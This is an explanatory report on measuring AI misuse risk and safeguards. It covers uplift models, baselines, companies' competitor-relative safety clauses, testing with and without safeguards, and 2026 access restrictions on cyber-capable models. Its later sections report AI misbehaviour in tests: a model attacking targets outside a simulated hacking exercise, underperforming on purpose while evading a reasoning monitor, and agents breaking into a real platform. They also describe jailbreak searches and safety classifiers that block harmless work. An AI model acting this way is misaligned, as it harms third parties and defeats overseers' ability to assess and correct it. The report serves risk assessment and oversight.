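The first is that a novice needs at least two weeks to have any chance of success. This seems reasonable for making a pathogen today, but a developer would have to revisit it as models improve, because a model that could do most of the planning might lower the minimum.

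The researchers also assume a fixed number of attempts each year, although a more helpful assistant may attract new attackers. Suppose the safeguarded assistant in the example raises the number of attempts from 20 to 30, with the same mix of short and long ones. Expected successes rise to 0.222 while the baseline stays at 0.082, so the uplift more than doubles, from 0.066 to 0.140. Tests of the model and its safeguards would not detect this increase in attempts.

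Another assumption is that each attempt is independent. Attempts by attackers who share a jailbreak clearly aren't, although this affects the pattern of harm more than the average. An average of 0.148 successes a year could mean one success about every 7 years or ten together about every 68 years, and hospitals and governments would probably find ten together much harder to handle.

The most restrictive assumption is that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. It ignores the possibility that an assistant helps a novice make a more dangerous pathogen, which would increase D. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a broader approach to hacking, using scenarios that range from phishing by low-skilled criminals to espionage by the most capable groups. The researchers estimated every risk factor in each scenario without AI,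 then how AI would change it. This allows for more kinds of uplift but requires many more estimates, each of which can be wrong.

The last two assumptions are that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to a helpful-only assistant, and that they gain nothing from making more than a fixed number a day. Real attackers would probably pursue whichever requests got through and look elsewhere for the rest. The red team can work through the requests in any order, which partly accounts for this. Assuming a daily limit is reasonable for a novice who has to do laboratory work between questions, but much less so for hacking, where a program can send thousands of requests a day and act on the answers immediately.

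The method fits slow attacks that need help at many stages. The researchers say this kind of safety case is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm.

### How reliable are the experts' estimates?

The red team can measure E(r), but experts have to estimate most of the other figures, and small differences in their estimates can matter. In the example, the uplift would rise from 0.066 to 0.094 if two of the 20 attackers persisted for 40 weeks instead of giving up after 4, and experts probably can't estimate the number of persistent attackers that precisely.

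*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.

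Forecasts of such a rare event are difficult to check, but people can test forecasters on easier questions. Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the trial's results with people's predictions. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts. This suggests that developers should consult good forecasters as well as specialists, although predicting a trial's results is different from predicting how many people will attempt an attack.

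The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from language models, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. They evidently expect outbreak risk to rise much less than laboratory skill. A developer that multiplied p_pre by five after such a trial would probably overestimate the risk.

Experts can also be too willing to accept a number they are given. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test for this, in which researchers secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before asking a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. A reviewer who misses false figures adds little to the estimate. One reviewer is far too few to judge experts in general, but a regulator could ask developers to run the same test on their own experts.

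The safety case calls its uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but says an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. It also warns against handling this uncertainty with cautious estimates throughout, because overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The caution compounds, so if experts double their estimates of the number of attempts, the damage per success and the added chance of success to be safe, the estimated uplift is eight times as high.

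Developers can deal with this by varying each input to see which ones change the answer most, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for models of residual risk. They can also report results that depend less on guesses. In the invented example, safeguards remove about 74% of the uplift from the helpful-only assistant. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of that percentage, so errors in expert estimates of either don't affect it. Total risk still depends on both, so a regulator who wants to cap expected harm needs estimates of them.

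### What should the model be compared with?

The example so far compares the assistant with having no assistant. Developers can choose other baselines, which can make the same model look much safer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two main types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of company policies found that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

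*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates a no-AI baseline by starting with the frequency of similar past events, adding case studies and incident reports, and having an expert review the result. This works best for crimes such as ransomware, which leave a long record. There is much less history for an engineered pandemic. The baseline also gets harder to estimate over time, because attackers now use AI and recent records no longer show what they could have done without it.

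Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Researchers can measure this directly by giving one group an AI model and another group only a search engine. The comparison is practical, but what counts as a conventional tool will change. If people start to count last year's chatbot as one, the baseline will include AI.

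Koessler and colleagues think that where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, a risk threshold should usually apply to the increase in risk rather than the total. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The choice of baseline can then decide whether a model passes. In the example, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.066 expected successes a year compared with no assistant, but only 0.008 compared with a rival's model that attackers could already use and that leads to 0.140 expected successes a year.

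### How can comparisons with rivals let risk rise?

Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 0.01 expected successes a year above the most dangerous model already available. The first model raises the total from 0.082 to 0.090, which the rule allows. The second raises it to 0.098, which is also allowed because the first model is now the baseline. After ten such releases, the total is 0.162, almost twice the starting value, even though every release followed the rule. If the baseline had stayed at 0.082, the second model would have broken the rule.

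*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The problem is worst for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a hosted model to lower the baseline again, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so one careless release could raise the baseline for everyone permanently.

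Some companies had already written comparisons of this kind into their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, reviewed the policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The wording varied a lot:

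| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
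| Google DeepMind | It may adjust its security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model meets the critical threshold only if a threat scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

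Anthropic's position had loosened. In 2023, it would have relaxed its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It adopted the broader wording in October 2024.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can get the helpful-only success rates in the example whatever other developers do. A company that keeps its own safeguards would then annoy legitimate users and spend money without making anyone much safer.

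Williams and colleagues point out that this holds for misuse only under three conditions. Attackers have to know about the rival's model, and they have to be able to switch to it easily. A novice may choose an assistant only because it's the best known, and running an open-weight model takes equipment and some skill. The third condition is that the two models aren't more useful together than either is alone. If one is better at planning and the other at writing code, an attacker gains from having both without safeguards. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold and the other two are questionable.

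A company would also have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as the company thinks and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It would know much less about a competitor's model. A company under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that a rival's safeguards are poor.

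Even perfect assessments wouldn't remove the problem, because companies may react to each other. If one drops its safeguards, several others could follow at once to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Koessler and colleagues raise a related worry that if companies count the risk they expect rivals to add in future, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival helps somewhat, because if two companies both kept to it, neither could become less protective than the other. But a third company without such a condition could still lead both to reduce their protections to just above its own level.

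Other industries rarely accept this sort of argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires new systems to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so repeated comparisons can't push risk upwards.

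The law may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. A developer whose model was one of several that helped an attacker could face a similar claim, although Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis.

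According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice seems to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. It's less clear whether a company can do the same for safeguards against misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists the lack of a shared baseline as one of the difficulties frontier AI has added to ordinary risk management.

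A regulator could set the limit relative to a fixed baseline, such as the estimated risk without modern AI, and require every developer to report against it. Developers could still report how they compare with rivals, which helps show where extra protection would do the most good. For instance, if a rival's open-weight model already accounts for most of the risk, money spent on screening DNA orders may protect people better than another filter on a hosted model. But a company would still have to report the increase above the fixed baseline, even if another company's model already posed the same risk.

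## What do tests with and without safeguards show, and how far can they be trusted?

A developer that reports risk against a fixed baseline still has to measure what its model can do without safeguards, and how much of that users can still access with them in place. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that developers should publish both results, and tested four leading models from 2024 to show why publishing only one can mislead.

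### What do the two results mean together?

Bowen and colleagues divide models by whether they have dangerous skills and whether they reliably refuse dangerous requests. Each combination has different implications for release.

| Dangerous skills without safeguards? | Refusals | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | It can probably host the model or release the parameters, since an attacker would gain little by removing the refusals. |
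| No | Weak | It may still be able to release the model, but it needs better refusals before a more capable successor arrives. |
| Yes | Strong | It may be able to host the model with restrictions. It should keep the parameters private, and it needs very reliable safeguards before it lets customers fine-tune the model. |
| Yes | Weak | It should strengthen the safeguards before considering any kind of release. |

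The researchers had no access to helpful-only versions of the four models, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions worded mildly enough that the finished models almost never refused. To test refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. An automated grader then checked whether each model had complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
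|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

If a regulator treats a score above 60% as dangerous, OpenAI could host o1 and concentrate on protecting its parameters from theft. GPT-4o had about as much chemistry knowledge but complied with half of the dangerous requests, so it would need stronger safeguards before any release. If the regulator sets the limit at 80% instead, all four models would be acceptable, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would only be a reason for concern about its successor.

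These results are out of date. The test used only 39 requests, so the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers. The researchers also seem to have made these requests directly, whereas an attacker would try jailbreaks. They offer the figures as an illustration and warn against treating them as definitive.

A survey of what companies published at the time found large gaps. Google reported dangerous-capability tests only for the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it refused. Meta wrote one sentence about chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it had tested. OpenAI's report on o1 came closest to what the researchers wanted. Outside testers mostly had access only to finished models.

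### What do developers report now?

OpenAI published much more about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card includes results from several outside groups, among them SecureBio and Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges in attacking real software and hardware, number solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
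| Exploit-writing tasks completed with standard access | 5% | 2.4% |
| The same tasks completed with access for vetted defenders | 90% | 92% |
| Biology requests refused, of those SecureBio thinks a model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed by SecureBio's count | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra solved more than twice as many attack challenges as Sol, but someone with standard access got fewer exploits from Astra than from Sol. A rule aimed at residual risk is meant to produce this sort of result. The exploit-writing test is limited evidence of reduced risk, though, because OpenAI designed it to check whether safeguards get in the way of legitimate defenders, and a low completion rate doesn't show what a determined attacker could get. The 92% figure also means much of the protection depends on who gets vetted access.

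The biology results show how much a refusal rate depends on the choice of requests. In OpenAI's own test of the most severe biology requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time without help from the separate monitors. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, and 82.9% of its requests were refused. Both figures can be right, because the two organisations chose different requests and may disagree about which ones a model should refuse. SecureBio also notes that answers to unrefused requests vary in risk, so we can't conclude that the other 17.1% all produced dangerous help.

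A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so the last row of the table matters too. Astra's better refusals seem to have come with more refusals of harmless requests. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes how one developer reduced this side effect. On a test called FrontierBench, the share of tasks that set off Anthropic's safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5% with Claude Opus 5, while measures of resistance to attack changed little. A test score is a poor guide to a model's ability when classifiers interrupt 42% of the tasks.

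OpenAI's jailbreak tests make the improvement between models look larger than it probably is. Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. But other AI models had been instructed to write these prompts to get past GPT models, and OpenAI says low scores are expected for its earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's score probably reflects more than familiarity with known attacks.

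Attacks developed against Astra itself are a harder test than fixed prompts. OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. They found more jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The search made the product safer, but it also showed that Astra still had serious weaknesses despite its high refusal rate on the fixed prompts.

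Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra protections that stop it performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If testers give both forms the same tasks under the same conditions, they can attribute a difference in the results to the safeguards.

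### How much can outsiders check?

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, groups current practice into five kinds of intervention: filtering training data, training the finished model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling access to it, and testing it before release. The tests inform decisions about the release and the design of the other safeguards. If the tests are wrong, a developer may release a model with safeguards that are too weak, so it matters whether anyone else can check the tests.

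OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra and two versions with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had called for governments to get this kind of access, because outsiders who see only the finished model have to rely on the developer's account of the model without safeguards. Four private organisations also searched for jailbreaks before the release. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which made it easier to look for weak points.

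None of the four teams found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first assesses how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak allows, then whether the model is still good at the task, since some jailbreaks make a model less capable. This is a sensible way to rank jailbreaks, but a jailbreak that fell short of the criteria could still help an attacker with one important step. To use the result in an uplift calculation, a regulator would also need to know how many hours the teams spent.

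Some of the other outside testers had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, and AISI couldn't finish testing whether Astra evades monitoring during long tasks. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on safeguards because some details could help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but a government agency could read the full report in confidence.

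Without such checks, a developer's figure can be almost impossible to interpret. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, discusses xAI's claim that, even without filters, its models answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak. But the post says that one of these models answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. It acknowledges that xAI may have deliberately made its safeguards narrow, and that they may work well within those limits. Still, a reader who saw only the 1% figure wouldn't know what xAI had counted as harmful.

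The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence about how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they share. An earlier instalment of the same project, summarised in the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update*, found that companies' safety commitments were hard for outsiders to verify. The Astra card clearly improves on what companies published in 2024, but it is still one company's account of its own product.

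### Does a result describe the model or the product?

AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside a simulated hacking exercise. In the scenario, earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Other language models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it couldn't harm any real system. OpenAI's card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some of them, it created fake identities and tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When AISI's instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500.

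The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives a higher figure from AISI's later report. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results show what Astra does without the classifiers. The released product has them, along with a separate monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. The 29.2% rate of attacks on outsiders in difficult hacking tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for customers, but the protections may not reduce it to zero. OpenAI says the monitor works alongside the model, so some harm can occur before it steps in, and it can't automatically pause some requests from other programs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than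 its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. Measuring how well the protections work would require repeating the same test with all of them on.

Astra also often considered that the situation might be simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it believed the situation was simulated, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would act on real networks. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

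Testing a model without its usual safeguards can cause harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is better evidence of the risk inside the company than of the risk from customers. Bowen and colleagues had recognised that creating helpful-only models adds security risks, and wanted companies to restrict access to these models. A rule that requires tests without safeguards should therefore also require secure places to run them.

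### Does a high score mean real help?

Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. But a written test leaves out most of what can go wrong in a laboratory, and a novice using Astra would still have to do the lab work, so the scores don't show that the novice could outperform a virologist.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the Active Site trial that forecasters had tried to predict. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Both groups could use the internet. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

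These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for the models' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial gives no sign that the models helped people finish the whole set, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled the success rate. A later analysis that combined results from the individual tasks estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit.

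The trial is good evidence that high test scores don't automatically lead to laboratory success. But its models dated from mid-2025 and were much weaker than Astra, so it is a poor guide to how much a current model would help a novice. Real attackers might also have more time, experience or practice with AI than the trial's novices.

In hacking, the gap between a score and real help is probably smaller, because the model can do much of the work itself. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used web browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. It found several previously unknown flaws and had a working exploit after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, but Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI gave Astra web access and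 up to 64 helper agents, which may explain some of the difference.

A low score can be misleading too. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, picks the easiest, and chooses test tasks that represent them. It then shows that the model fails those tasks. If the model can't manage the easiest attacks, it probably can't manage the harder ones. The institute thinks this works for models well below the danger threshold. Close to the threshold, small doubts about the tests matter, and the developer also has to show that its safeguards work.

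One such doubt is that the model may deliberately do badly. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. The experiment weakens any safety argument that relies on a low score, though it doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

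### Why do tests with safeguards give only a lower bound on risk?

Bowen and colleagues describe tests of the finished model as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because nobody can find every way around the safeguards. More exactly, the tests show the minimum amount of the model's ability that an attacker can reach. The laboratory trial suggests that access to this ability may be of little use, so a successful jailbreak in a test doesn't establish a minimum for actual harm.

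Safeguards that block every attempt in a test can still fail in use. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards and all fail. If attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate all 1,000 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. If the public then made a million similar attempts, about 3,000 could succeed. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same methods as the testers, so it doesn't cover methods that none of the testers thought of.

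AISI has measured how long experts take to find such weaknesses. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, and more than seven hours in the second. The second model took roughly forty times as long, but seven hours is still less than one working day for a skilled person, and another team might be faster.

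OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it tries to make them slow and expensive to find. Because attackers can share these jailbreaks, the average refusal rate is a poor measure of the danger. If a model refuses 99% of jailbreak prompts but the other 1% share a trick that works on almost any request, an attacker needs only that trick. OpenAI therefore also runs a stricter test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

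Someone who steals a model's parameters escapes the filters, monitoring and account bans, and can try to train away the refusals. Tests of the hosted product can't measure how likely a theft is. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals. The post considers SL3 appropriate for current models, on a security scale that runs up to SL5. Only SL5 would assure safety, but the post argues that even a careful company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful competitors would put that company under pressure to move quickly.

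A residual risk estimate therefore has to include the chance of theft as a separate item. In the earlier example, safeguards reduce expected harm from $45 million to $6 million a year. If there is also a 10% chance each year that thieves publish the parameters on the first day, expected harm rises to about $9.9 million. The Frontier Model Forum describes early work on estimates that account for how safeguards perform together and how secure the surrounding systems are.

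Attackers don't need to steal open-weight models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Ignorance* that people can efficiently draw harmful behaviour out of these models by changing their parameters or internal calculations, and that there isn't yet a robust science of managing the risk. Bowen and colleagues found that versions of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned to be helpful-only refused far less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions. A low compliance rate on release day is therefore very weak evidence of what people will be able to get from an open-weight model a week later.

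O'Brien and colleagues instead removed potentially harmful material from the training data. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* reports that the resulting models resisted later attempts to make them harmful. Filtering the data moves a model from "yes" to "no" on dangerous skills in the table of four combinations, which refusal training can't do.

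## Is restricting access a success in itself?

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can decide who uses it. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all limited access to the models that were best at hacking. These limits reduce harm only if they hold back attackers more than defenders, or if the defenders with access use the time to fix their systems. We know a good deal about who had access in 2026 but very little about whether either condition was met. Regulators may still be tempted to make restricting access their goal, because anyone can see a limit and count the people it affects.

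### Who restricted access in 2026?

In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead provided the model for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted its partners to find and fix more flaws before attackers had a model as good.

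By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

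A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to Glasswing partners. The government intervened three days later. The table separates what the government required from what the companies chose to do.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | Who could use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Withhold Mythos Preview from the public | Anthropic | About 50 organisations |
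| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | On paper, US nationals |
| 12 June | Switch both models off | Anthropic, to comply | No customers |
| 26 June | Allow Mythos 5 for trusted partners | Commerce Department | Around 100 US organisations |
| 26 June | Release GPT-5.6 only as a preview | OpenAI, at the administration's request | Partners approved by the government |
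| 30 June | Lift the controls | Commerce Department | The public for Fable 5, selected organisations for Mythos 5 |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra but hold back its advanced cyber abilities | OpenAI | Customers in stages, with full cyber abilities for a few testers |
| 6 October | Offer three levels of vetted cyber access | Anthropic, with the government helping to review the highest level | Approved security professionals |

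The figure of 100 organisations comes from press reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.6 is hard to classify because, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration but had received no order like Anthropic's.

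OpenAI set the limits on Astra under its own safety policy. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners, called alpha testers, got the model's full cyber abilities. Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme received Astra first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

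### What did the June order achieve?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

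The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order hadn't required a general shutdown. A rule that treats two groups differently works only if the developer can tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

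The order probably took little away from attackers. Anthropic tried the same task on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some security experts took a similar view. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, describes the prompts as support for defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the order.

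The government may have had reasons it didn't share. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but accepts that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If officials thought Amazon had come close to finding one, it was reasonable to want the model offline while they checked.

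The order did lead to a change in the safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, which fits Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. To judge the order, a regulator would have to weigh these effects. Judged by access figures alone, the order would look like a complete success, because foreign customers had no access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, but American customers had none either.

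### Can a developer restrict the use instead of the user?

A developer can offer partial access to a model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out a plan to give people the model's results without letting them prompt it. For example, a hospital might buy a security product that runs Mythos 5 in the background. The hospital would receive a list of suggested patches but couldn't ask the model to write an exploit. This seems a good arrangement for routine patching, but it won't help a defender with a problem that the product's designers didn't foresee.

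Some defenders need to work with the model directly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for them:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits and carrying out authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
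| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, and those seeking either of the higher levels must also run background checks on their staff and use devices that the organisation controls. These conditions make it harder for an attacker to pose as a defender or steal a defender's account. Anthropic set up the programme voluntarily, but it now reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government.

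Price limits access too. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 and $40, which is 68% less. For a small hospital, the lower price may matter as much as a change in the rules about who can apply, but a regulator who counted only approved users would miss it.

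### What could a regulator count?

The number of vetted users is the easiest figure to collect. Wingrove and Metz report that about 200 firms had Mythos through Glasswing in June. In April, OpenAI was expanding its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. These totals don't show which programme protected more people, because a charity with two employees would count as one member of Glasswing, just as Microsoft does.

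A better measure is the share of exposed systems whose defenders have access. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members were 0.1% of them. But Anthropic chose members with unusually wide reach, and it estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, so the share of exposed systems covered was probably much higher than 0.1%. Anthropic didn't give that share when it expanded the project. A regulator could estimate it by listing the systems that run a vulnerable program and counting those whose operator or software supplier has access. This method would count a hospital as covered if its supplier had the model, even if the hospital hadn't installed the supplier's patch.

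Unauthorised use is harder to count, because people who steal or share an account try to look like its owner. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, links to a story with a headline about unauthorised users gaining access to Mythos. A headline is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many people got in or whether they did any harm. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A low count could still mean that a developer is bad at detecting intruders, so a regulator would want outside testers to try to get in and report how many of them the developer caught.

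The last thing to count is how often legitimate users are turned away. This needs at least two rates, one for failed applications and one for approved users whose work the filters still block. Anthropic warns that approved users may find permitted work blocked. The delay matters as well. A security researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning, applied to the verification programme and was approved by the afternoon. That is quick, but one person's experience can't establish a refusal rate. Neither rate would include people who never applied because they expected to fail or didn't know the programme existed.

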